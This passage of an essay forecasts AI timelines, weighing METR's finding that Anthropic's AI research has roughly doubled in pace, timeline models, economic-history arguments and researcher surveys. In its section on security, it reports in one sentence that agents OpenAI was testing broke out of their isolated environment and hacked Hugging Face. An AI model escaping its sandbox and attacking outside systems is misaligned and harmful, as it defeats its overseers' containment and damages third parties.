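Staff at AI companies use better models and have more practice with them, so they could well gain more than the developers in the trial. They may also misjudge the gain in the same way. In an Anthropic system card, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, with a few very high answers raising the mean. When the LessWrong user wunan pointed to these figures, someone replied that they didn't believe them because the users could be making the same mistake as the developers. By October 2026, staff using Anthropic's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

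METR places little weight on such surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that people judge their own speed-up poorly. Infobae reports that METR called the October answers, from informal Slack polls, very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and the whole company speeds up less than individuals do.

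Output is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that this implies an uplift above 2x for individual researchers from coding agents alone. If code accounts for a third of a researcher's output on a logarithmic scale, and nothing else changes, eight times as much code only doubles that output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. This estimate assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code.

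Anthropic has also started to measure how much of its research AI does. By its index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. The company used its own models to rate the tasks. The index is also weak evidence of when AI will take over the remaining work, since choosing a research direction may matter more than hundreds of routine tasks.

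In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. That direction seems to matter a great deal, since by OpenAI's own figures its agents succeeded at only 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours in October. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. *2027*, a personal newsletter by therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" for AI self-improvement in November. It also quotes the Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is another name for the feedback loop.

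These sources give different figures and measure different things. The trials measure speed on a single task, the surveys measure how productive people feel, and the index counts tasks. None directly shows whether better AI is arriving sooner.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied that directly between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using Anthropic's data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviews with its staff. It estimated that Anthropic had improved its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and then, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

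The unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October, made a large difference. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably think there had been one jump, at Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7x, and METR's was higher because it included newer models.

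METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it had lasted, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers rather than working alone. METR stressed that this share was very uncertain, and most of the evidence for it is secret.

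If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate of 1.9x from benchmark scores, it speeds up AI progress by about 1.7x. That implies AI makes researchers far more than 1.7 times as productive, because part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which don't depend on their productivity. Training computation usually grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so algorithms supply about 44% of progress on a logarithmic scale. If computation keeps growing at that rate, algorithms must improve 2.6 times as fast as usual to make total progress 1.7 times as fast.

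Even that understates the work involved, since researchers also need chips for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computation^0.45

With the same chips, 2.6-fold faster software progress would require 5.6 times as much research labour. By the same calculation, the 12x that staff reported would make total progress about 2.3 times as fast, which is within METR's range. The survey results are therefore less absurd than they look when compared with a doubling, though the calculation doesn't show whether the staff were right.

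Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, it found no sustained doubling and concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already passed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Others could reasonably disagree, since the estimates of the speedup fall on both sides of 2x and AI's own contribution, at 1.7x, is slightly below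 it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that the size of the effect was hard to determine, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. Anthropic had a reason to look successful because it was about to sell shares to the public, although it had also just called for the industry to slow down. METR takes no payment from AI companies.

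### Why the November forecast moved to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down substantially. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. METR's report was their largest single reason. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November.

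The group estimated that the acceleration was now five months ahead of AI 2027. In its first check, by contrast, uplift had been the scenario's worst miss, at only 17% of the predicted level, according to a discussion at Second Thoughts. Some of the change probably reflects better information, since METR had seen models that nobody outside Anthropic knew about.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods:

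| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's index of automated tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Toy model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, if software progress can sustain itself | some time in 2027 |
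| Full model, using only simulations that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

The straight-line method gives 2027 even though it assumes no further acceleration. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the claim that Anthropic is already moving at twice its old pace.

To get the earliest date in the table, the group ran its existing model many times and kept only the simulations in which AI sped up progress by about 1.7x in November. Few simulations met this condition, and they showed unusually fast futures. When the group also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2x, the dates became later. The group didn't treat any single method as decisive.

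Discarding the other simulations makes sense if the 1.7x is right. But when a model gives a result less than a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. At the bottom of METR's range, total acceleration would be 1.3x and AI's contribution about 1.24x, which is close to what Greenblatt had expected for the year. Giving that possibility some weight would mean keeping more of the slower simulations, which would lead to a later date. Nearly all the methods also use METR's findings or Anthropic's internal figures, so the five that point to 2027 aren't independent confirmations. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

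Others were more cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, although he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed down. In September, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, had published a paper tentatively extrapolating that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

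### Reasons to doubt the loop

The blogger titotal published a long critique of the original AI 2027 timelines model in 2025. That model gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the length of the first doubling is fixed, the curve becomes infinite on the same date whether AI starts with ten-second or ten-hour tasks. The model's early date therefore came largely from the choice of curve, and titotal argued that the model mostly expressed its authors' existing beliefs in mathematical form.

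One author accepted some of the criticisms. The August 2026 model also relies less on the time horizon, but a similar problem remains with research taste. The model assumes that taste keeps improving exponentially above the human range. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median and has 3.7 times the median taste, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have 3.7³, or about 50, times the median taste. Nobody has seen a researcher like that, so no data show whether experiments that good exist.

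A shortage of chips for experiments could also slow the loop, because an AI with many good ideas still has to test which of them work. Under Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labour with the same chips makes software progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it 12.6 times as fast. Those are large speedups, but the formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing chips. If it can't, the pace of progress would level off once the chips were fully used. Better research taste could delay that point by getting more from each experiment.

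Tadepalli thinks chips already explain much of what METR found. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but experiments also use computation, and a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Counting those extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to below 50%. Roughly, if labour and experiment computation grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of 80% is 44%. AI would still be the reason for the extra chips, so there could still be a feedback loop, but it would depend partly on buying hardware, which takes money and factories and can't speed up as quickly as software.

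Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently due to reasoning models. Much of this acceleration happened in 2024, when AI could do little to help researchers. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it includes most of the rise of reasoning models, but another new method could have had a similar effect since October 2025. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR saw no obstacle that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

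Evidence from real work supports the early dates less. Naam finds that the length of research task OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. He has little data from Anthropic, which has not published figures in the same detail. METR's evidence of a doubling comes from Anthropic and rests mainly on tasks that are easy to check. Both findings could be true if AI is improving quickly at such tasks and slowly at the rest, or if Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI. Comparable figures from both companies would help show which explanation is right.

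Economists have also studied this feedback loop. In a July note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham presented a paper on whether the feedback could become strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. In September, Cunningham and his co-authors concluded that it was not yet strong enough. This is compatible with METR's finding, because AI can double the pace of research even while each further improvement takes more effort than it saves.

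A forecast for 2030 doesn't require an answer to that question. If Anthropic kept up its doubled pace without accelerating further, the four years to the end of 2030 would bring as much progress as eight years at its old pace.

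## Evidence from the economy and from earlier technologies

METR's estimate of a doubled pace describes one company's models. People who expect slower change usually argue from the wider economy. They point out that technologies this important are rare, that earlier ones took a long time to raise productivity, and that most firms have gained little from AI so far. This evidence should count heavily in forecasts of growth and employment, but it is a weaker guide to what happens inside AI companies, in science or in computer security.

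### A forecast that ignores today's AI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. Once a year, this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

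He treated each year as an attempt with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Under a rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance that the next such attempt succeeds after n failures is 1 ÷ (n + 2). After 64 failures, from 1957 to 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But it also gives a 50% chance in the first year. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that, under this rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within ten years with 91% probability.

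Davidson therefore chose the starting chance himself. If it is 1 in X, his preferred version of the rule becomes

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (X + n)

To choose X, he looked at how often people had succeeded at comparable things, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. He favoured a starting chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the starting chance is 1 in 300, the 64 failures lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

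Years may be the wrong unit, though, since the field does far more research in a year now than it did in 1960. Davidson's estimate rose from 4% to 8% when he counted each 1% increase in total research effort as an attempt, and to 15% when he instead counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. He averaged the three versions, set aside some probability for AGI being impossible, and arrived at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18% by 2036.

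Six more years have passed. Updating the calendar-year version to include them gives a 1.1% chance of AGI between 2027 and 2030, and counting research effort or computation might raise that to about 4%. Someone who starts at 4% and ends at 40% must think the evidence from today's AI is 16 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't. That claim is strong but not absurd. In 2021, Davidson's method probably overestimated the near-term chance, because AI was then so far from AGI. Now that AI can do hours of skilled programming, the method overestimates the chance by much less, and may underestimate it.

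The method also weakens a common argument for late dates, that seventy years of research have failed to produce AGI. That record barely lowers the estimate if AGI looked hard from the beginning. According to Davidson, anyone who used it to put the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% would have to think that in 1956 AGI had looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Growth history

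Forecasters can get very different base rates from economic history, depending on how much of it they use. US output per person has grown by close to 2% a year since about 1870, through electrification, cars, computers and the internet. World output has not grown by 10% in any year since at least 1950. Applying Laplace's rule to those 76 years gives a 5% chance of such growth in at least one year by the end of 2030, which is probably too high, for the reason Davidson gave.

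Over thousands of years, however, growth has sped up. The economist Robin Hanson estimated in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) that the farming economy doubled about every 900 years. The industrial economy doubles within a couple of decades. Another jump of similar proportions would cut the doubling time to weeks or months. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted a single accelerating curve, with random shocks, to world output since 10,000 BC. In its median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. The infinity comes from the formula, as it does with a superexponential time horizon. Growth in recent decades has also been slower than the curve implies.

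One explanation for the long acceleration is that more people had more ideas, which raised output and fed still more people. That loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that can do the work of researchers could restore it, because a larger economy could build more AI. The long record therefore makes explosive growth more plausible but gives no particular reason to expect it before 2030.

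### Electricity and computers

Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. The economic historian Paul David observed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the turn of the century. The big gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains the delay using the example of factories switching from steam to electricity. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. The gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around an assembly line. That required new labour laws and new ways of hiring and training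 workers, and the whole change took about 40 years.

Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, and then by nearly 3% a year for about a decade. The faster growth began about 25 years after the first microprocessor and 15 years after IBM's personal computer.

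When computers eventually raised annual productivity growth, they did so by one or two percentage points in one country. The same gain from AI, even if it began tomorrow, would leave world growth far below 10%. For growth to reach 10% by 2030, AI would have to be a different kind of technology or spread in a different way.

AI reaches people faster than electricity did, because hundreds of millions already own the phone or computer they need, whereas a factory had to wait for power lines. But electrifying factories took 40 years mostly because people had to learn how to organise them, and better equipment did little to shorten that learning.

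### AI as normal technology

In 2025 Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor used this history to make the best-known argument for slow change, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will face the same constraints as other powerful technologies. They still expect it to matter as much as the industrial revolution.

They divide the path from an invention to its effects into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws change to suit it. In software, language models are the capability and coding agents are the product, and developers have begun to work out good habits for using them. In the last stage, every company might write its own software, leaving hardly any software industry. Narayanan thinks this stage takes decades and has not really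 begun, even in software.

Narayanan gives several reasons why better AI might not speed up adoption. One is that when his group tested models released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can safely hand those over. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten at any task, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. Ordinary benchmarks give both agents the same score. Prospect describes one practical consequence that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied, which is that AI tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis often failed in real hospitals.

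Other delays have nothing to do with AI's abilities. A new medical treatment may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself, would remove none of these obstacles, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in their original essay.

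Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, thought that was the main point of disagreement. The guide concedes in a footnote that its whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. By July 2026 Narayanan had conceded a little more. He said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, and was willing to suppose that a company might achieve recursive self-improvement within a year. He expected it to help most with things that are easy to measure, such as speed and efficiency, and much less with creativity.

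Critics argue that a slow start doesn't mean AI will stay slow. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. *Lab vs. Life*, from Second Thoughts, compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a game-playing program. When the article appeared, Waymo's cars still could not use freeways or drive in snow after two decades of development and careful road trials. AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself. A technology follows the usual slow path when its makers can learn only from its use in the world. It is still unclear how much of AI research can advance without such use, as AlphaZero's chess did.

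80,000 Hours adds that AI should become easier to deploy as it gets closer to replacing a whole worker. Firms have to redesign their workflows to use a tool, but a good enough digital employee could read the handbook and join the existing team. Narayanan replies that factory owners also hoped for a drop-in replacement. But an AI agent, unlike an electric motor, can ask a colleague how things are done. If agents become reliable enough to learn a job this way, the 40-year precedent will be much less relevant.

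Some firms appear able to adopt AI quickly. Ken Griffin, the head of the hedge fund Citadel, complained in January 2026 that AI reports were insightful for a few sentences and garbage after that. In May he said agents were doing in hours or days work that usually takes people with master's degrees and doctorates in finance weeks or months. This is one executive's impression, in an industry that can afford to experiment, and it does not show what the work was worth.

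Narayanan and Kapoor also made a prediction that doesn't take decades to test. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Giving to charity isn't obviously against a donor's interests, so the prediction may still hold as worded. But the result counts against the idea behind it, that human performance at such tasks is already near its limit.

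### Erdil's case for later dates

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Ege Erdil expects AI to automate the whole economy and set off explosive growth. But in Erdil (2025), *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, written while he was at Epoch AI, he argues that this will take much longer than most people in the field think. His median estimate was that all remote work would be automated in about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

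Erdil's argument begins with a revenue target. Wages make up about 60% of American output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. The world economy is four times as large, which suggests $30 trillion, but Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs. He calculated in April 2025 that Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, would reach that revenue in seven or eight years if its revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, but would take centuries if it added the same number of dollars every quarter, as it roughly had since early 2023.

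Erdil thought the truth lay in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled. He based this on internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s, once a year. After adjusting for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since.

Nvidia's revenue later reached $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, 106% more than a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). At that rate, annual revenue would be about $385 billion, which would have to double about 5.7 times to reach $20 trillion.

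| If Nvidia's revenue, from mid-2026 | It reaches $20 trillion a year |
|---|---|
| Keeps doubling in just under a year | around the start of 2032 |
| Grows 30% more slowly after each doubling | about 2045 |
| Adds the same amount each year as in the last | in about a century |

The slowdown Erdil expected had not begun, and annual growth was faster than when he wrote. Still, his preferred curve gives almost the same date as before, because the date depends far more on the next five doublings than on the one just completed. All three dates are well after 2030. Revenue can't rule out earlier automation, since AI could become capable before customers pay for it, but Erdil is right that a simple extrapolation doesn't point to remote work disappearing by the end of the decade.

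An earlier date would require some feedback loop, and Erdil doubts the one that most forecasters rely on. He argues that a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, that experiments need chips however clever the experimenter is, and that many software improvements work only at large scale and so depend on more hardware. He called these arguments "not very strong" and gave a 10% chance that, at some point over the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much new hardware. METR's finding at Anthropic makes that 10% look somewhat low but does not contradict his view, because a doubling is far short of tenfold and extra computing for experiments may explain part of the doubling.

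His remaining argument is about how much computation AI will need. Computers do arithmetic billions of times faster than people, but translate only about a thousand times faster and research on the web less than ten times faster. Evolution prepared human brains much better for some tasks than for others, so AI's advantage shrinks as it moves on to the tasks that brains do well. Erdil therefore assumes that AI that automates all remote work will at first need about as much computation as the brains it replaces.

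Erdil puts a brain at 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which makes about 10²⁵ for everyone alive. Nvidia's chips supplied 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, so their total would have to grow 2,500-fold to match. Erdil expected it to pass that level in about 20 years. At 3.3-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of recent growth, it would do so by mid-2031. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year at the end of 2028, when limits on chip production may begin to bind, the date would be about 2036. Remote workers are only a fraction of humanity, so matching them alone would take less computing power and happen sooner.

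Erdil's calculation leaves out much of what could make AI workers better than human ones. For example, they might think many times faster than people, which could bring discoveries sooner even if the number of researchers stayed the same. Erdil replies that such advantages had not yet shown up in revenue. In 2025 AI earned about $10,000 a year per H100-class chip, roughly the same as average output per person worldwide, and revenue per chip had not grown since ChatGPT appeared. H100 rents rose 50% during 2026, which suggests that revenue per chip has begun to grow.

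His own forecast for automation has moved roughly two decades earlier in three years. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, his median for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years away, compared with 13 for Ajeya Cotra and 4 for Daniel Kokotajlo. By November 2026 his median for full automation, a slightly different milestone, was 2040. He expects the economy to respond later still. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median for American growth above 5% a year as 2055–2060.

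### What firms and workers have done with AI

Data from 2025 and 2026 show AI spreading steadily through the economy with modest effects. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of a large sample of businesses, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If the share keeps rising at that rate, six percentage points a year, about half of American businesses will use AI at the end of 2030. The survey counts a shop that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot the same as a bank that runs thousands of agents.

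How much people use AI matters more than how many have tried it. Narayanan notes in his World Bank conference slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Even if people got twice as much done in those hours, output per hour would have risen by 3.5% at most. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that less than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its reasoning models on a given day, nearly a year after OpenAI released them. Both figures predate the coding agents of 2026, and use has certainly grown since.

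Large companies have gone further. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profit is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because firms spend money on AI before it pays off and competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers. Still, rapid adoption without an increase in the share of firms that profit from it is what we would expect from the history of electricity.

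The clearest evidence of a bottleneck comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Narayanan offers an explanation. Developers first decide what to build, then write it, then test, deliver and maintain it, and writing was only about a third of the work. If that third becomes 2.8 times as fast and the rest stays the same, total output rises by

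1 ÷ (2/3 + (1/3 ÷ 2.8)) − 1 ≈ 27%

which is very close to the 30% in the study. Part of that match may be luck, since coding activity isn't the same thing as speed. The same formula is a useful check on AI companies' own figures. Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code would make its developers 1.4 times as productive, not twice as productive as Thomas Kwa estimated. His calculation assumed that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else, and this one assumes that it can't.

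Overall employment has hardly changed, though young people are an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have used payroll records to compare workers of different ages in jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, puts employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. AI may not be the only cause, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. If three million young Americans would otherwise hold such jobs, the gap is about 570,000 people, or 0.2% of the country's adults. That is far less than the fall of ten percentage points used as the illustrative threshold for a very unusual world.

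Employment doesn't always fall in professions exposed to AI. About ten years ago, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that there would be almost no radiologists within five years, but there are more now than there were then. Machine translation was nearly as good as human translation almost a decade ago, yet the number of translators has stayed about the same. When a task becomes cheaper, people often want more of it. That protects jobs only while part of the work still needs a person, so these cases are poor evidence about AI that could do all of it.

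### How much these data can show about 2030

Figures published in 2026 describe what firms did with earlier and weaker models. More importantly, people who expect rapid change would have expected most of the same figures, because they think AI will transform research before it transforms the economy. A flat profit share in 2026 is therefore only slightly more likely if they are wrong. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2030, and thinks data this modest was 70% likely if it is coming and 95% likely if it isn't. The data should lower the forecast to 33%. The same figures would be much stronger evidence if they were still flat in 2028.

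Slow adoption also does little to limit some kinds of change. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. Its engineers know the technology, its managers want it to succeed, and much of its work is already on computers. A shortage of training data from real jobs could still hold the company back, but Davidson argued in a September 2026 piece for Forethought that this would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing one.

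Science falls somewhere in the middle. A mathematician can check a proof without a factory or a regulator, and 80,000 Hours reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Drug development depends on trials that last for years, so even a superb AI chemist in 2027 would lead to few approved medicines by 2030. The condition proposed earlier for the pace of research requires three fields outside computing to double their speed. Mathematics and parts of theoretical physics could plausibly do that within four years, but it would be much harder in fields that depend on long experiments.

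Slow adoption may even make security worse. In 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They didn't need Hugging Face to adopt anything. But defenders have to install updates and replace old systems, and many work for the slow institutions that Narayanan describes. The longer they take, the more targets a capable attacker will have.

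### How much economic change would count as very unusual

World output growth of 10% in a year is a demanding condition, as a rough calculation shows. White-collar wages are about a quarter of world output. If AI let firms do all of this work with half the labour, and everyone it freed found equally productive work elsewhere, world output would rise by about 12.5%. Spread over five years, that would add 2.5 percentage points a year and raise growth from 3% to 5.5%. For growth to reach 10%, more than half of the total gain would have to come in a single year.

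Building data centres could make up some of the difference. Keeping up recent growth in computing until 2030 would require the industry's capital spending to rise from $4 trillion to $8 trillion in one year. That increase would be about 3% of world output, though some of it would replace other investment. Faster research could add more, but mostly later. On this evidence, growth of 10% by the end of 2030 is unlikely even if AI can do most office work by 2029.

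Employment could change sooner, because a firm can stop hiring long before it learns to produce much more. But a ten-point fall in the employment rate would put about one in six American workers out of a job. A lower threshold for growth would be much easier to meet. If growth above 5% in the United States counted, the halving of white-collar labour in the example might be enough on its own.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* argues that the future Narayanan describes, in which AI takes over broad areas of human work, would be highly abnormal. He would presumably agree that it would look strange to someone from 2026, but he expects it to take decades. A person who accepts his whole account should give low probabilities to the growth and employment conditions for 2030. That person could still expect a very unusual world by then, because an attack by AI agents or a government order to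 halt development would not depend on firms reorganising.

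## Surveys, forecasting panels, company leaders and markets

Few people have time to study lithography, economic history and time horizons themselves, so many rely on what informed people believe. Researchers, forecasting panels, executives and investors have all given some kind of answer, with probabilities for 2030 ranging from about 5% to more than 50%. The answers differ partly because the groups were answering different questions and partly because each group has its own reasons to favor earlier or later dates.

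### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has four times since 2016 surveyed researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. The surveys mainly ask when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), assuming that nothing disrupts scientific work. They also ask when every occupation will be fully automatable. AI Impacts turns each person's answers into a probability curve, averages the curves and reports when the average reaches 50%.

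| Survey taken | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the third from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts published the latest results only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The respondents had not seen the coding agents of 2026. The date for HLMI changed most between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, by 13 years, and ChatGPT was released between the two.

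The gap in the last column is hard to justify. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could also do every job. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is decades later in every survey. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question is about when machines could do the jobs, not when firms would use them.

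The order of the questions may explain some of it. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when particular jobs, such as surgeon, would be automated, including one they thought would be among the last. Thinking about specific jobs probably brings more obstacles to mind than thinking about "tasks" in general.

Smaller changes to the question also affect forecasts. Some respondents were given dates and estimated the probability of HLMI by each one, while others were given probabilities and estimated the dates. People in the first group tend to give later forecasts, perhaps because they anchor on the dates they see. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. They also mention an older finding, from a small set of predictions, that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless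 of when they are asked. The latest median forecast for HLMI, 18 years away, falls within that range.

For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. People with strong opinions about the future of AI may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts found in 2023 that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, and it argued in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method is. Comparing response rates can show whether, say, senior researchers are missing, but not whether people who find the subject silly are, because nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't reply.

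The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these conferences than they used to, and this would make the survey's dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth. Company staff see newer models, but they also chose to work at companies trying to build AGI, and many own shares in them.

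A small media poll from October 2026 gives much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had written AI papers when AGI would exist, meaning a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five. Together, these groups make up 66% of respondents, but that share is not the probability of AGI by about October 2031. If everyone gave AGI a 55% chance by 2031, all of them might pick a date before then.

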